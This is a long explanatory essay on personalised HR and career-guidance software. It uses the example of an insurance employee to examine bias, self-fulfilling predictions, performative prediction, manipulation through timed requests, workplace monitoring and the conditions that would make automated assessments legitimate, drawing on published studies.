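Equal treatment usually means applying the same rule to everyone in the same position, but a common rule can be unfair. Suppose Marta's colleague Daniel is partly deaf and the insurer coaches everybody by phone. Written feedback would give him more equal access to the coaching. If he also uses a screen reader that slows down each case, a lower weekly target might be fair too. Software that compared his file count with everyone else's would make the effect of an unsuitable tool look like poor performance.

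Personalisation can therefore make work fairer for Daniel, but the same information can also be used against him. A system that detected his medical appointments might stop suggesting demanding projects, on the assumption that he would want less pressure. The missing suggestions would create the kind of barrier to work and promotion that written feedback removes. It also matters whether Daniel or the system decides what he needs. He can ask for an adjustment and explain why it would help, but he cannot correct an assumption that nobody has told him about.

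The salary and negotiation advice raises the same issue. If women on average care more about flexible hours, the models' advice would suit more of them than advice designed for men. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group average to someone who has said nothing about her own preferences is still statistical discrimination, even if the average is correct. They add that preferences depend on circumstances, and cite evidence that the difference between men and women narrows when the long-term reduction in pay is made clear.

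The reply is persuasive for employment terms, because employees can state their preferences directly. The software could show everyone the same 25 terms, with the likely effect of each on pay and promotion, and let each person rank them. That would be more personal than a guess based on a first name. The reply is less persuasive when employees don't know what they need. New employees, for example, may not know which course to take, and a prediction from the records of similar people may be the best guide available. Whether the prediction is fair depends on how "similar" is defined and whether the employee can see and challenge the comparison.

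Tailoring also makes unfairness harder to prove. Someone who suspects discrimination typically points to a colleague in the same position who was treated better, but when everyone has a different plan, nobody is quite comparable. If Marta asks why Tom received the supervision course and she did not, the insurer can list a dozen differences between their records, any of which might have produced the result. Individual pay offers raise the same difficulty, and discrimination statutes deal with it in different ways.

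An employer could partly check a career guidance system for bias against women by running a woman's record again with a man's name and seeing whether the advice changes. But if she worked part time for a year after having a child, the employer must decide whether to keep that year in the man's record. If it keeps the year, the test would miss a disadvantage that falls mostly on women, but if it replaces the year with full-time work, it compares her with someone who has more full-time experience. The employer cannot use statistics to decide which comparison is fair, because the answer depends on whether it ought to hold that year against anyone.

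### Are algorithms easier to correct than managers?

Defenders of these systems can point out that human managers produced the ratings at the retail chain, and that the usual remedies showed little promise there. Benson and colleagues found that the gap in potential ratings was smaller under female managers, but these managers also rated everyone lower. Highly rated managers gave higher ratings overall, but with a wider gap.

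Benson and colleagues simulated two ways of narrowing the gender gap in promotions. When they removed potential ratings and sex from the promotion rule, the gap fell from 1.7 percentage points to 0.6. The predicted performance of those promoted also fell, because the ratings helped to predict performance. When they kept the ratings but raised every top-performing woman's by one level, the gap disappeared and predicted performance rose. They warn that managers could cancel out this adjustment by giving women lower ratings in advance.

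A firm can test software for bias on thousands of records in an afternoon, change one setting and test it again, which it cannot do with managers. But the obvious correction, telling the software to ignore gender, may not work. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models scored female applicants higher than male applicants in a Japanese setting. Telling the models to disregard name and gender did not remove the bias, but deleting the name removed nearly all of it. Deleting names would do less for existing employees, because their files contain years of other clues to their gender, such as colleagues' comments about "her" work.

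Only employers with access to the system and a reason to audit it have this advantage. Many firms depend on an outside supplier for that access, and the supplier can update the model after the audit. Employees are in a weaker position still. Marta, for example, cannot see what the same coach told a man with her record. A single model also applies its bias to the whole workforce, whereas bias varies between managers. That variation did not protect women at the retail chain, where enough managers erred in the same direction to produce a gap across the firm.

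## Can a prediction about an employee make itself come true?

A prediction can do lasting harm even if it is not biased against any group. If an employer acts on a random error, the error can become a real difference between two employees. The prediction is then self-fulfilling, meaning it comes true because people acted on it. A label may change how a manager treats an employee, and a recommendation may change which skills the employee acquires. The employer is unlikely to notice, because it never sees how the people it passed over would have done.

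### How a random error becomes a real difference

Suppose Marta and her colleague Tom both have a skill level of 50 points. The insurer's software measures skill with some error and scores Tom at 52 and Marta at 49. Each year the insurer has one place on a course that raises skill by 4 points, and it always gives the place to the higher scorer.

| | Tom's skill | Marta's skill |
|---|---|---|
| At the first scoring | 50 | 50 |
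| After one year | 54 | 50 |
| After two years | 58 | 50 |
| After three years | 62 | 50 |

The software scored Tom three points above Marta when the two were equally skilled, and three years later he is 12 points ahead. Anyone who compared the old scores with current skill would conclude that the software's prediction had been right. If the errors had favoured Marta, the same check would have suggested that she was the better employee.

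New scores each year would probably not correct the mistake. Tom and Marta had equal chances of winning the first place, but a year later Tom's lead is real. If the errors in the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, Marta then has only about an 8% chance of outscoring him. If he wins again, her chance falls to about 0.2%.

The insurer has no financial reason to look for the error, which harms only Marta. The course adds 4 points whoever takes it, so the two employees' combined skill is 112 either way.

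Giermindl and colleagues warn that firms may make this mistake across a workforce by treating the gap that training created as evidence that their analytics works.

### Managers who expect less

Some of the best workplace evidence that a manager's expectations can change performance comes from French supermarkets. In *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017) followed 204 new cashiers in 34 stores over 4,371 scheduled working days. They classed the 28% with names of North African or sub-Saharan African origin as minority workers. A computer program set the new cashiers' shifts without asking for their preferences, so the researchers could compare the same person's work under different managers.

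Managers took an implicit association test, which measures bias by timing how quickly people sort words. They scored as more biased if they were faster when North African names shared a side of the screen with words such as "incompetent". The table shows how minority cashiers' work changed, relative to that of other cashiers, under a manager whose bias score was one standard deviation higher.

| Measure | Average for all cashiers | Change for minority cashiers |
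|---|---|---|
| Absence | 1.6% of days | 1 percentage point higher |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | 0.28 lower |
| Time between customers | 28.7 seconds | 1.2 seconds longer |
| Time at work | About as scheduled | 3.3 minutes shorter |

Across all days, minority cashiers performed about as well as other cashiers. But on days with unbiased managers, they served an estimated 9% more customers than the others. A model trained on the stores' records would therefore have rated the two groups as equal and underestimated what minority cashiers could do.

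The biased managers seem to have been distant rather than hostile. Minority cashiers did not report that these managers disliked them, but were less likely to remember the managers afterwards. Biased managers also gave minority cashiers fewer cleaning duties, which suggests that the managers avoided talking to them. Cashiers scanned about 1.5 more items a minute when working with managers they later remembered. A "low potential" label could have a similar effect on Marta if it led her manager to give the Thursday meeting to someone else.

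The study did not test such labels. It measured associations with a group, using a test whose scores correlate at only about 0.56 when people retake it. It also compared one day with another, so it could not detect skills that cashiers failed to learn. A software label might do more harm in one respect, because the next manager can still see a rating on file, while the cashiers got away from a biased manager when the shift changed.

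Other researchers have deliberately changed managers' expectations and found that people perform better when someone in charge expects more of them. This is called the Pygmalion effect. *Ancient Pygmalion joins contemporary management* (2000) combined 17 studies of 2,874 people and found an average gain of 1.13 standard deviations. With a gain of that size, the average person in the high-expectation group would outperform about 87% of the comparison group.

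An insurer should not expect an effect that large. Results varied widely, and the effect was stronger in the military, among men and among people who had faced low expectations. Karakowsky, DeGama and McBey, in *Deconstructing Higgins*, point to inconsistent findings when the leaders were women. As late as 2004, McNatt and Judge, in *Boundary conditions of the Galatea effect*, described their experiment as the first test on professionals' actual job performance that used neither invented information nor training. It concerned people's expectations of themselves. Studies that raise expectations also provide only indirect evidence of how a low rating affects an employee.

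*Pygmalion in the pipeline* (Sabat, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examined expectations that managers formed on their own. Managers at a financial services company rated new employees' abilities in their first week, and gave Black and Hispanic employees lower ratings than White employees. Three months later, employees whose managers had expected less of them were less confident, but only if they were dissatisfied with their supervision. Lower confidence was associated with more pessimism about their future at the company, which was in turn associated with resignation. But the estimated effect of race on resignation through this chain was not statistically significant. The analysis covered 228 of 2,303 new employees, and some managers may have noticed real differences in ability.

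### Skills that employees never acquire

Recommendations can lead employees onto different career paths even if managers treat them all alike. If software offers Marta the course on complex injury claims, a year later her file will contain more evidence of technical skill but still none of supervision, so the next recommendation will favour the specialist path more strongly. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape the data later used to train or confirm it.

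Employees' own sensible choices may help a prediction come true. Glover and colleagues cite economic theories in which workers correctly expect that an employer will not fully reward a skill, so they do not invest in learning it. Their lack of skill then confirms the employer's low opinion. Marta would have little reason to pay for an evening course in supervision if she never saw a vacancy that required it.

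She could break the loop by applying for the team-leader job anyway, but her manager may not want to lose her. *Talent Hoarding in Organizations* (Haegele, 2022) reports that three-quarters of managers at a large firm admitted to holding on to good workers. The practice was detectable in their ratings of workers' talent, and it deterred workers from applying for other jobs in the firm. A career model trained on these ratings and applications could therefore score an employee as lacking potential or ambition because her manager wanted to keep her.

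### Mistakes that the employer cannot see

An employer learns how someone performs in a job only after giving that person the job. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem because the outcomes, or labels, exist only for the people selected.

Suppose the insurer's software recommends 20 of 100 employees for team-leader posts. All 20 are promoted and 16 succeed, so the software appears to be 80% accurate. Of the 80 employees passed over, 30 would also have succeeded. The software was therefore correct for 66 of the 100 employees, but the insurer can see only four of its 34 errors, the failed promotions.

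Retraining uses the same incomplete evidence. The four failures lead the model to rate similar people lower, but nothing in the data shows that it was wrong about the other 30. If Marta is one of the 30, her file will only record another year as a claims analyst.

### Predictions that change their own data

Computer scientists call a prediction performative if acting on it affects the predicted outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that considers a borrower risky and so charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

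In ordinary training, the aim is to minimise a model's average error on data that do not depend on the model. Perdomo and colleagues drop that assumption. They write θ for the model's settings, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on the model, and ℓ for its error on a case Z. The model's performative risk is its average error on the data it helps to create:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

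A model is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining would not change it.

One of their examples can be adapted to promotion. Suppose that without software, 60% of employees with a good early record would succeed as team leaders, compared with 40% of the rest. Managers give more help to people with better predictions. Each percentage point that a prediction is above 50% raises the person's chance of success by 0.3 points, and each point below 50% lowers it by the same amount. The first model predicts 60% for employees with a good early record, and 63% succeed. The retrained model predicts 63%, and 63.9% succeed. With further retraining, the predictions and success rates settle at about 64% for this group and 36% for the rest.

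The final model passes any test of calibration, because 64% of the people given a 64% chance do succeed. Yet the model has widened the gap between the groups from 20 points to almost 29. A model that minimised performative risk would widen it further, because people are easier to predict when they are pushed towards extreme outcomes. It would predict a 75% chance of success for the favoured group, of whom 67.5% would succeed.

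The example also gives some reason for optimism. If the two groups had started out equal, a mistaken prediction of 60% would have led to 53% succeeding. The next model would have predicted 53%, and the error would have faded with each retraining. This result depends on Perdomo and colleagues' assumption that a model has the same effect regardless of what came before. Tom's courses do not fit this assumption, because he keeps what he learned. Retraining is therefore better at correcting temporary effects, such as a manager's attention, than accumulated ones, such as skill.

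*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that many standard learning algorithms reach a form of stability when their predictions affect the data, although this may involve choosing at random among several models. Stability means only that the predictions fit the outcomes, which may still be bad for employees.

### Employees flagged as likely to leave

A performative prediction can also make itself false. If the insurer raises Marta's pay because of her predicted flight risk and she stays, the warning will look like a false alarm. *Middle Managers, Personnel Turnover and Performance* (Friebel, Heinz and Zubanov, 2020) reports a randomised trial in which a retail chain's chief executive asked store managers to do what they could to reduce resignations, and the resignation rate fell.

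The warning might instead lead her employer to deny her a place on a course. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, reported this worry in *The Dangers of Using Predictive Analytics to Gauge Employee Flight Risk* (2020). In it, the analyst Ben Eubanks pointed out that opportunities to grow are a major reason many people stay. If Marta resigned because she missed the course, the warning would look accurate. An employer that judged the software only by its accuracy would count the harmful response as a success and the helpful one as a failure.

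A prediction that an employee will resign could start to reinforce itself before she leaves. Workday's attrition model, for example, considers whether employees feel they are growing professionally, so refusing her a course because of that prediction could raise the estimated risk for her group.

This worry rests on expert opinion and plausible reasoning. No published study appears to measure whether managers withhold training because of a flight-risk flag, and the indirect evidence is mixed. At the retail chain that Benson and colleagues studied, managers gave higher potential ratings to people they thought might leave, which suggests that some managers would respond to a flag by offering more. A firm could test this by showing the flags to a random half of its managers and comparing the training that the two groups' staff receive. Such a trial looks practical, since *Managerial Attention,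 Employee Attrition, and Productivity* (Wu and Liu, 2021) describes a six-month experiment in which managers at a spa chain in China received a weekly list of employees to talk to.

### What the remedies cost

An employer can learn about people it would normally pass over by giving some of them a chance, which is called exploration. One method, the upper confidence bound algorithm, favours people about whom the model is uncertain. Suppose the software predicts a score of 60 for Tom as a supervisor, give or take 5, and 57 for Marta, give or take 12. Marta's margin is wider because her file contains less evidence. A model that selects the highest predicted score would choose Tom. The upper confidence bound algorithm compares the top of each range, 65 and 69, and chooses Marta. Her results then improve the model's later predictions about people like her.

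Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested this method on past applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. They estimated what would have happened if the company had used different methods to choose whom to interview.

| Who chose the interviewees | Interviewees eventually hired | Interviewees who were Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
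| Ordinary model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% |

The model that explored produced five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the ordinary model, but still did much better than the recruiters. The company did not use either model, and the researchers had to infer how applicants it never interviewed would have done from the results of similar applicants. The models also did better than the recruiters when the researchers used two other methods.

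Exploration has greater drawbacks when the opportunity is a year-long management programme. The firm may wait years for the result, and whoever would otherwise have had the place loses it. The method also doesn't help Marta if the model assigns high confidence to a wrong prediction about her. A lottery among qualified employees would give her a chance even then. If the insurer reserved two of its 20 places for a lottery, it would learn little from two people a year, but an early score would not permanently shut anyone out.

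Employers could also let labels expire, for example by deleting ratings of potential after a year and asking someone who has not seen them for new ones. That would stop an old label from influencing a new manager. It would not help Marta once Tom had taken the course, because a fresh and accurate assessment would still put him ahead. Keeping only the latest rating also loses some accuracy. If two supervisors' ratings correlate at 0.65, the average of the two has a reliability of about 0.79. If the same manager gives the new rating, deleting the old one may change little.

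Hiding employees' scores from managers would prevent them from reacting to a label, but it can also stop them from helping those employees. Grabe and Sliwka (2025), in *Managing Skills in Organizations*, ran an experiment with 2,582 service technicians who took regular online tests of their technical skills. In a random half of the teams, the firm told technicians not to share their results with their managers and managers not to ask. All technicians could still see their own results and propose training.

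Over six months, technicians in the teams with hidden results received 52% fewer training courses, an average of 0.18 each instead of 0.37. They took 8% longer over customer service tasks and about 3% longer over troubleshooting, though the troubleshooting result was only marginally significant. Among technicians who answered a survey, job satisfaction was 0.2 standard deviations lower in these teams. Grabe and Sliwka estimate that the slower work cost up to about $1 million a year.

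Hiding detailed test results from managers reduced participation in the tests from 79% to 72%, mainly among less skilled technicians. Managers also held fewer development meetings. The firm's works council had argued that showing managers these results was unnecessary and might discourage people from taking the tests.

This is strong evidence against hiding test results that show what someone needs to learn, but weaker evidence against hiding flight-risk scores or potential ratings, which do not show which course someone should take. Hiding these scores and ratings from managers would also achieve little if the software still used them to decide who got the training.

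SHRM's article recommends a compromise, which is to report flight risk only for groups. Marta's manager would then know that the team had a problem, but not whom the software had flagged as likely to leave. However, the manager could not direct help to the person who needed it, and in a team of three might guess who it was anyway.

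## When does personalised guidance undermine an employee's autonomy?

A system could predict accurately, treat groups fairly and avoid self-fulfilling errors, yet still leave Marta with less say over her own career. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of what autonomy requires in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, summarise his three conditions as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. At work, this means Marta needs the capacity to judge her options, real alternatives to choose from, and freedom from coercion and manipulation. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that Raz's account is deeply relational. On that reading, her autonomy depends on how her employer treats her as well as on how well she thinks.

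### Real options

Raz imagines a person trapped in a pit who can decide when to eat and sleep but nothing more important. That person makes many choices but lacks an adequate range of options. Likewise, the variety of jobs open to Marta matters more than the number. Thirty specialist posts that differ only in location give her less choice than one specialist post, one team-leader post and one job in another department.

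If software decides who takes a supervision course, an employee with a low score loses that option. If it only ranks vacancies, the employee can still scroll down to a team-leader post, but may never do so. Yeung (2017) makes this point in *‘Hypernudge’* about search engines, whose users are free to look through hundreds of thousands of results but are likely to visit only those on the first page or two.

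Yeung distinguishes automated decisions from guidance, which leaves the decision to the person who receives the suggestion. In personnel software, that person is often the manager. If the software suggests to Marta's manager that Marta should specialise, the manager is free to disagree, but Marta may learn only that somebody else got the course.

*Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (Konjen, 2025) lists the capacity to deviate from an algorithm's recommendations among the signs of autonomy at work. Marta has that capacity if she can ignore the suggestion to specialise and still apply for the supervision course on equal terms, but not if ignoring it lowers her potential rating.

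Software can also give employees options that their managers would restrict. Haegele found, for example, that managers hold on to good workers. An open list of vacancies would show Marta the team-leader job even if her manager didn't mention it, and a private AI coach could help her prepare an application before her manager knew she was interested. This is a good argument for software that employees can use on their own behalf, provided the firm lists every vacancy and lets people apply without their manager's permission.

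### The capacity to judge them

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) divide autonomy into competence and authenticity. Competence is the ability to think through a choice and act on the result. Authenticity means that a person would, on reflection, endorse her goals and reasons as her own. Susser and colleagues do not expect people to reflect on every decision, and they accept that society shapes everyone's goals.

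Career software can improve Marta's competence by telling her about jobs she had never heard of. It helps her less if it recommends a job without giving reasons. If the screen shows "technical specialist, 92% match", she cannot tell whether the figure reflects her skills, her colleagues' past moves or the insurer's shortage of specialists, and she would have reason to weigh each of these differently.

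Even when advice is excellent, it is still valuable for an employee to decide for herself. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even if a decorator would do it better, and feels this more strongly about choosing his career and workplace.

In *The Challenges of Algorithm-Based HR Decision-Making for Personal Integrity*, Leicht-Deobald, Busch and colleagues (2019) discuss a more gradual loss, that of personal integrity, which they define as consistency between a person's convictions, words and actions. They contrast it with compliance, which means following an organisation's rules because it monitors people and rewards or punishes them. In their view, algorithmic decisions shift the balance towards compliance because people stop interpreting situations for themselves and trust seemingly objective rules too much. They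 add that algorithms lack moral imagination, the ability to recognise a moral dilemma and find a new way out of it.

Suppose Marta believes that a bereaved customer deserves a long call, but the coaching software marks every call over ten minutes as a weakness. At first she may take the long call and defend it to her manager. After months of low marks, she may cut these calls short without thinking about it. Leicht-Deobald and colleagues fear this kind of social control, which they call "anticipatory conformity", a term they take from Shoshana Zuboff.

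Their argument is conceptual, and they acknowledge some of its limits. Descriptive statistics can help people make sense of their work, and someone can act consistently on bad convictions. An insurer can also rightly require employees to follow rules against fraud, whatever they believe. The argument is strongest for work such as Marta's calls, where a good employee needs to recognise when the usual rule does not fit.

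### Two uses of the same data

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Persuasion, by contrast, offers reasons the person can weigh. Coercion is usually open, but it leaves the person only one reasonable choice.

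Suppose the insurer holds Marta's calendar, her messages and her past replies to requests. She has told the career software that she wants to lead a team. Her calendar shows that she is free on Thursday afternoons, so the software recommends a supervision course at that time. Suppose the same records also show that Marta accepts 30% of overtime requests overall, but 60% of those that arrive on the evening after a critical review. The software therefore waits until she has had a critical review before sending her an overtime request.

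Both messages are personalised, depend on a prediction and may benefit the insurer. The overtime request is manipulative because it exploits a weakness that Marta does not know the insurer is targeting. She is less able to refuse on those evenings, even though the overtime is no more attractive.

One way to check a message is to add the true reason for its timing. "You said you want to lead a team, and you are free on Thursdays" would make the course more appealing. "We are asking tonight because you rarely refuse after criticism" would probably make Marta angry. Susser and colleagues argue that to neutralise manipulation, people need to know who is influencing them, how and why. Marta would learn none of this from a general notice in the staff handbook that the software "optimises the timing of requests".

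Susser and colleagues hold that even well-meant manipulation does harm, because it interferes with how a person decides. Suppose the software advertised the supervision course on evenings when Marta felt insecure, because she was more likely to sign up then. In their view, this would harm her even though the course serves her own goal. They accept that a large enough benefit can outweigh this harm.

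Openness does not make coercion acceptable. If Marta knows that she will lose a promotion if she refuses overtime, the insurer has hidden nothing, but it has still put pressure on her. The insurer could avoid both concealment and pressure by asking the whole team for volunteers on Monday, giving them a day to reply and penalising no one for refusing.

### Nudges that adapt to the individual

A nudge is a change to the setting in which people make a choice that predictably alters their behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing the financial incentives. Yeung compares a speed hump, which slows every vehicle, including ambulances, with Google Maps, which suggests a route and, if the driver ignores it, suggests another from the new position. Yeung calls nudges like Google Maps hypernudges. They adjust to the person's responses and to patterns across the whole population,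 and they send data back to their designers.

In *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, Mills (2022) reserves the term hypernudge for a system of nudges that changes over time in response to feedback. Mills therefore regards some personalised messages as ordinary nudges, such as texts that reminded American school students to begin, finish or supplement a financial aid application, depending on how far each had got. In Mills's view, hypernudges may burden people with having to avoid the nudges, understand them, and put up with being part of an experiment. A coach that reminds Marta to finish her application resembles the text messages, but it becomes a hypernudge if it tries a different appeal every week until she gives in.

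An adaptive system could also manipulate Marta without anyone at the insurer planning it. If the insurer sets the software to maximise the share of overtime requests that employees accept, the software may vary when it sends them and learn that she is more likely to agree after a critical review. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, so the insurer might say that nobody manipulated her. But the insurer chose the target and allowed the software to vary the timing. If the insurer finds the pattern and leaves it in place, the exploitation becomes intentional. The insurer is also responsible for checking, since the risk is easy to foresee.

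In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) object that people can be manipulated and still be autonomous. They imagine Cordula, who uses an app meant to free people from social expectations. It reminds her of her goals, points out where convention may have shaped them and gives her chances to revise them. She stops seeing several old friends and starts training for a triathlon, and she fully endorses both changes. Klenk and Hancock consider her autonomous but think the app has an overpowering and illegitimate influence on her.

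The example is not decisive, because Cordula knows what the app is for and chose it for that reason. On Susser and colleagues' definition, it may not be manipulation. But Klenk and Hancock are right that identifying a manipulative message does not show how much autonomy someone has lost. They say that requires empirical research. A single badly timed request might take up one of Marta's evenings, but a coach that steered her away from leadership for years could change what she wants, and she might then sincerely endorse the result.

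Defenders of personalisation can reply that good managers have always adapted to people, for example by learning who prefers blunt criticism and waiting for a calm moment to raise a difficult subject. This usually respects autonomy because it helps employees think clearly. But a manager who waited until an employee was upset before asking for overtime would be manipulating that employee, and the same standard applies to software.

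Software differs from a human manager in the scale and visibility of its influence. Yeung notes that a speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time, whereas a single algorithmic nudge can affect millions of people at once. Marta might notice her manager's habit and discuss it with colleagues. Software could find a different weak moment for each of 5,000 employees, so they would be unlikely to recognise a common pattern.

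### What an employer has to know in order to tailor

To personalise guidance, an employer has to monitor employees. Leicht-Deobald and colleagues list browser histories, keystrokes, electronic calendars and location data from phones and fitness wristbands among the newer sources of data. They warn that these can extend monitoring to employees' health and private lives. They also describe Crane, software that analysed the feelings employees expressed in posts on Yammer, Microsoft's internal blogging platform. It showed managers how levels of excitement or confusion changed over time in a department or the whole firm, and which words were associated with each feeling. Since that example, which dates from 2012, language models have made it much easier to analyse what people write, although some countries now limit emotion recognition at work by law.

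Software can also infer things an employee has never told anyone. Suppose Marta blocks out every second Tuesday morning, turns down two long projects and reads the company's leave policy. A system might infer that she is ill, pregnant or planning to resign. If the inference is right, she loses the choice of when to tell her employer. She cannot correct a mistaken inference, because she does not know it exists. She may have agreed to share her calendar so that colleagues could arrange meetings, without expecting it to reveal anything about her health.

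Such inferences make manipulation easier, because an employer that knows when Marta feels insecure can choose that moment to ask for something. Even an employer that doesn't intend to manipulate her can restrict her options, for example by leaving her out of a demanding project because it assumes she is ill.

Consent gives employees limited protection. Yeung argues that even for users of online services, notice and consent do not settle whether adaptive nudging is legitimate. Employees are less free to refuse than those users because they depend on their wages. Leicht-Deobald and colleagues point out that employees can opt out of monitoring only with difficulty, if at all. Refusal can also provide information about an employee, as unanswered surveys do in Workday's attrition model.

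Willingness to accept monitoring seems to depend on how employers explain it. *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) cites surveys by the research firm Gartner in which 10% of employees were willing to let their employer track personal data in 2015 and 30% in 2018. The figure rose to 50% if the employer was open about the purpose, which still left half unwilling. Consent would mean more if employees could refuse without their manager knowing, keep access to the same courses and change their minds later.

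### How people react to monitoring by software

Raveendhran and Fast review earlier research in which monitored workers avoided the monitored areas, pretended to be busy or hid their most innovative methods from management. An employer that monitors more closely may therefore learn less about how people really work. They also report that employees find monitoring fairer and more acceptable when they have some control over it.

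*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments comparing algorithmic with human monitoring. In the first, 107 people recalled being monitored and evaluated by AI and by a person. They rated their autonomy at 2.81 out of 7 under AI and 3.32 under a person.

In the second study, 157 students thought of ideas for a theme park during a video call. After three minutes, either an "AI Technology Feed" or a research assistant told them that they were not producing enough. The students then worked alone on a similar task. Students in the AI group produced an average of 6.1 ideas each, compared with 8.4 in the other group, and 31% of them criticised the monitoring, compared with 7%.

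The assistant had been present for less of the call than the AI feed, so the third experiment (117 participants) made the two conditions more similar. The AI group again produced fewer ideas (6.2 against 7.7) and reported less autonomy. Lower perceived autonomy helped explain the criticism but not the weaker performance. Schlund and Zitek suggest that people feel more constrained under software because they expect it to misread behaviour that a human would understand.

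Research on people who work under such systems gives some support for this. Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance*, argue that judging behaviour out of context is a key influence on whether workers comply with surveillance, change what they do or resist. Their three-wave survey covered 435 European online crowdworkers, whose relationship with a platform differs from an employee's relationship with a manager.

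Raveendhran and Fast found an apparently opposite preference. In their first experiment, 117 students chose how an app would track them during a test, and 79% preferred an algorithm to a human analyst. In the second, 215 business students compared two job offers from firms that tracked their employees' social interactions with electronic badges. The students rated their likelihood of accepting the job at 3.54 out of 7 when an algorithm controlled the badge and 2.66 when a person did. They also expected to worry less about being judged and to have more autonomy with the algorithm.

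Both teams then varied the purpose of monitoring. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine working in telephone sales for a firm that analysed a sample of their calls. Raveendhran and Fast asked 1,101 employed adults to imagine wearing a smart badge at a retail firm. Some participants read that the data would be used for their development, and others read that it would be used to evaluate them or make decisions about them. The ratings below are averages on a scale from 1 to 7.

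| Purpose and analyst | Perceived autonomy (sales calls) | Intention to quit (sales calls) | Acceptance of tracking (badge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation or decisions, by algorithm | 2.49 | 5.20 | 2.91 |
| Evaluation or decisions, by a person | 2.85 | 4.92 | 2.59 |
| Development, by algorithm | 3.18 | 4.34 | 3.28 |
| Development, by a person | 3.03 | 4.55 | 2.81 |

In both studies, people reacted better to monitoring when its purpose was development, whether a person or an algorithm analysed the data. When the purpose was evaluation, people in the sales experiment felt less autonomy under an algorithm than under a person, whereas people in the badge experiment still preferred the algorithm. The type of data may explain the difference, since a person who studies everyone an employee talks to may seem more intrusive than one who listens to a few sales calls. If so, employees may prefer an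 algorithm when they fear embarrassment and a person when they fear being misunderstood.

People who prefer software to a human analyst may still prefer not to be tracked at all. In a further experiment by Raveendhran and Fast, with 1,063 participants, 82% liked the situation at an imagined firm that did not monitor them, compared with 47% when an algorithm tracked them and 40% to 41% when a person did.

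Most of these results come from brief tasks or imagined jobs, and they measure how autonomous people feel. Someone who does not notice a manipulation may still feel free. An insurer's staff could therefore report in a survey that they feel in control while the insurer manipulates them through the timing of its requests.

### Keeping coaching out of appraisal

If people react better to monitoring for development, an obvious safeguard is to keep coaching data out of appraisals. Marta could then admit that she finds angry customers difficult and practise with an AI coach, without worrying that her admission would lower her rating. Raveendhran and Fast tested a written promise that the firm would not use badge data for business or personnel decisions. The promise raised average acceptance modestly, from 2.75 to 3.05 out of 7, which is still below the middle of the scale.

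A real employer would also have to keep the promise. This is hard when one product handles both coaching and appraisal, as when Oracle's app uses comments from check-ins to recommend changes to ratings. Storing the data separately is not enough if the manager who reads the coaching notes also writes the appraisal. The safeguard has to apply to people as well as databases, and it has to stay in place when the manager or supplier changes and when the employer makes redundancies.

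Keeping test results from managers also has a drawback, because managers who cannot see them may arrange less training, as in Grabe and Sliwka's trial. Letting employees choose whether to share their results is a compromise, but it may give them little privacy. Suppose five employees score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50, and their manager assumes that anyone who doesn't share has the average score of 70. The two best employees then have a reason to share. The manager now assumes that the others have their average score of 60, so the employee with 70 shares too. That lowers the average to 55, and the employee with 60 shares. Only the employee with 50 has not shared, so the manager can work out that score.

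Grabe and Sliwka's firm prevented this by banning all sharing. An insurer could do the same and send training requests to a separate department, which would know that Marta needed a course but would have no part in her appraisal. This should preserve more of the benefit than hiding the results from everyone, although the trial did not test it.

The safeguard addresses the fear of evaluation but does not prevent manipulation. If the insurer bought the coach to reduce resignations, the coach could use what Marta wrote to time its advice for when she was most likely to give up on applying elsewhere, even if none of it appeared in her appraisal.

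## What would make an automated assessment legitimate?

Accuracy alone does not make an assessment legitimate. Suppose the insurer's software reads Marta's private messages to a friend and correctly concludes that she would struggle as a team leader this year because her marriage is ending. The insurer still had no business making that prediction. Nor does an honest mistake necessarily make an assessment illegitimate. If Marta takes a fair test of supervisory judgement on a bad day, the result will understate her ability, but she still has reason to accept it, provided she can take the test again.

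Employees' acceptance of an automated assessment does not establish whether it is legitimate. They may put up with an unsound score because they fear for their jobs, or reject a sound one because it is low.

### Five conditions

The standards must be relevant to the decision. Suppose the software ranks candidates for a leadership programme by how likely they are to stay for five years. The insurer has a real interest in keeping the people it trains, but if it selects people on that basis, it should not tell Marta that she lacks leadership potential. Standards can also fail because the data are a poor substitute for what matters. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that looked for patients with the greatest medical needs by predicting their healthcare costs. Because people have unequal access to care, costs are often a poor guide to need,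 just as Marta's file count is a poor guide to leadership.

She also needs reasons she can understand. A list of 200 weighted features would be complete but useless to her. A language model could turn the same score into a fluent paragraph about her "limited strategic outlook", which would be easy to read but might have nothing to do with how the score was produced. She needs to know which facts made the difference, so that she can say whether they are true.

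An explanation does an employee little good if nothing she says can change the result. Wang and colleagues consider a decision contestable only if the person affected gets an explanation, access to the data and to details of the model, and a way to have the decision reviewed and corrected. They cite a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that led to false accusations against 30,000 parents. Many of the decisions relied on incorrect data, and the parents had no recourse. The prime minister and cabinet eventually resigned.

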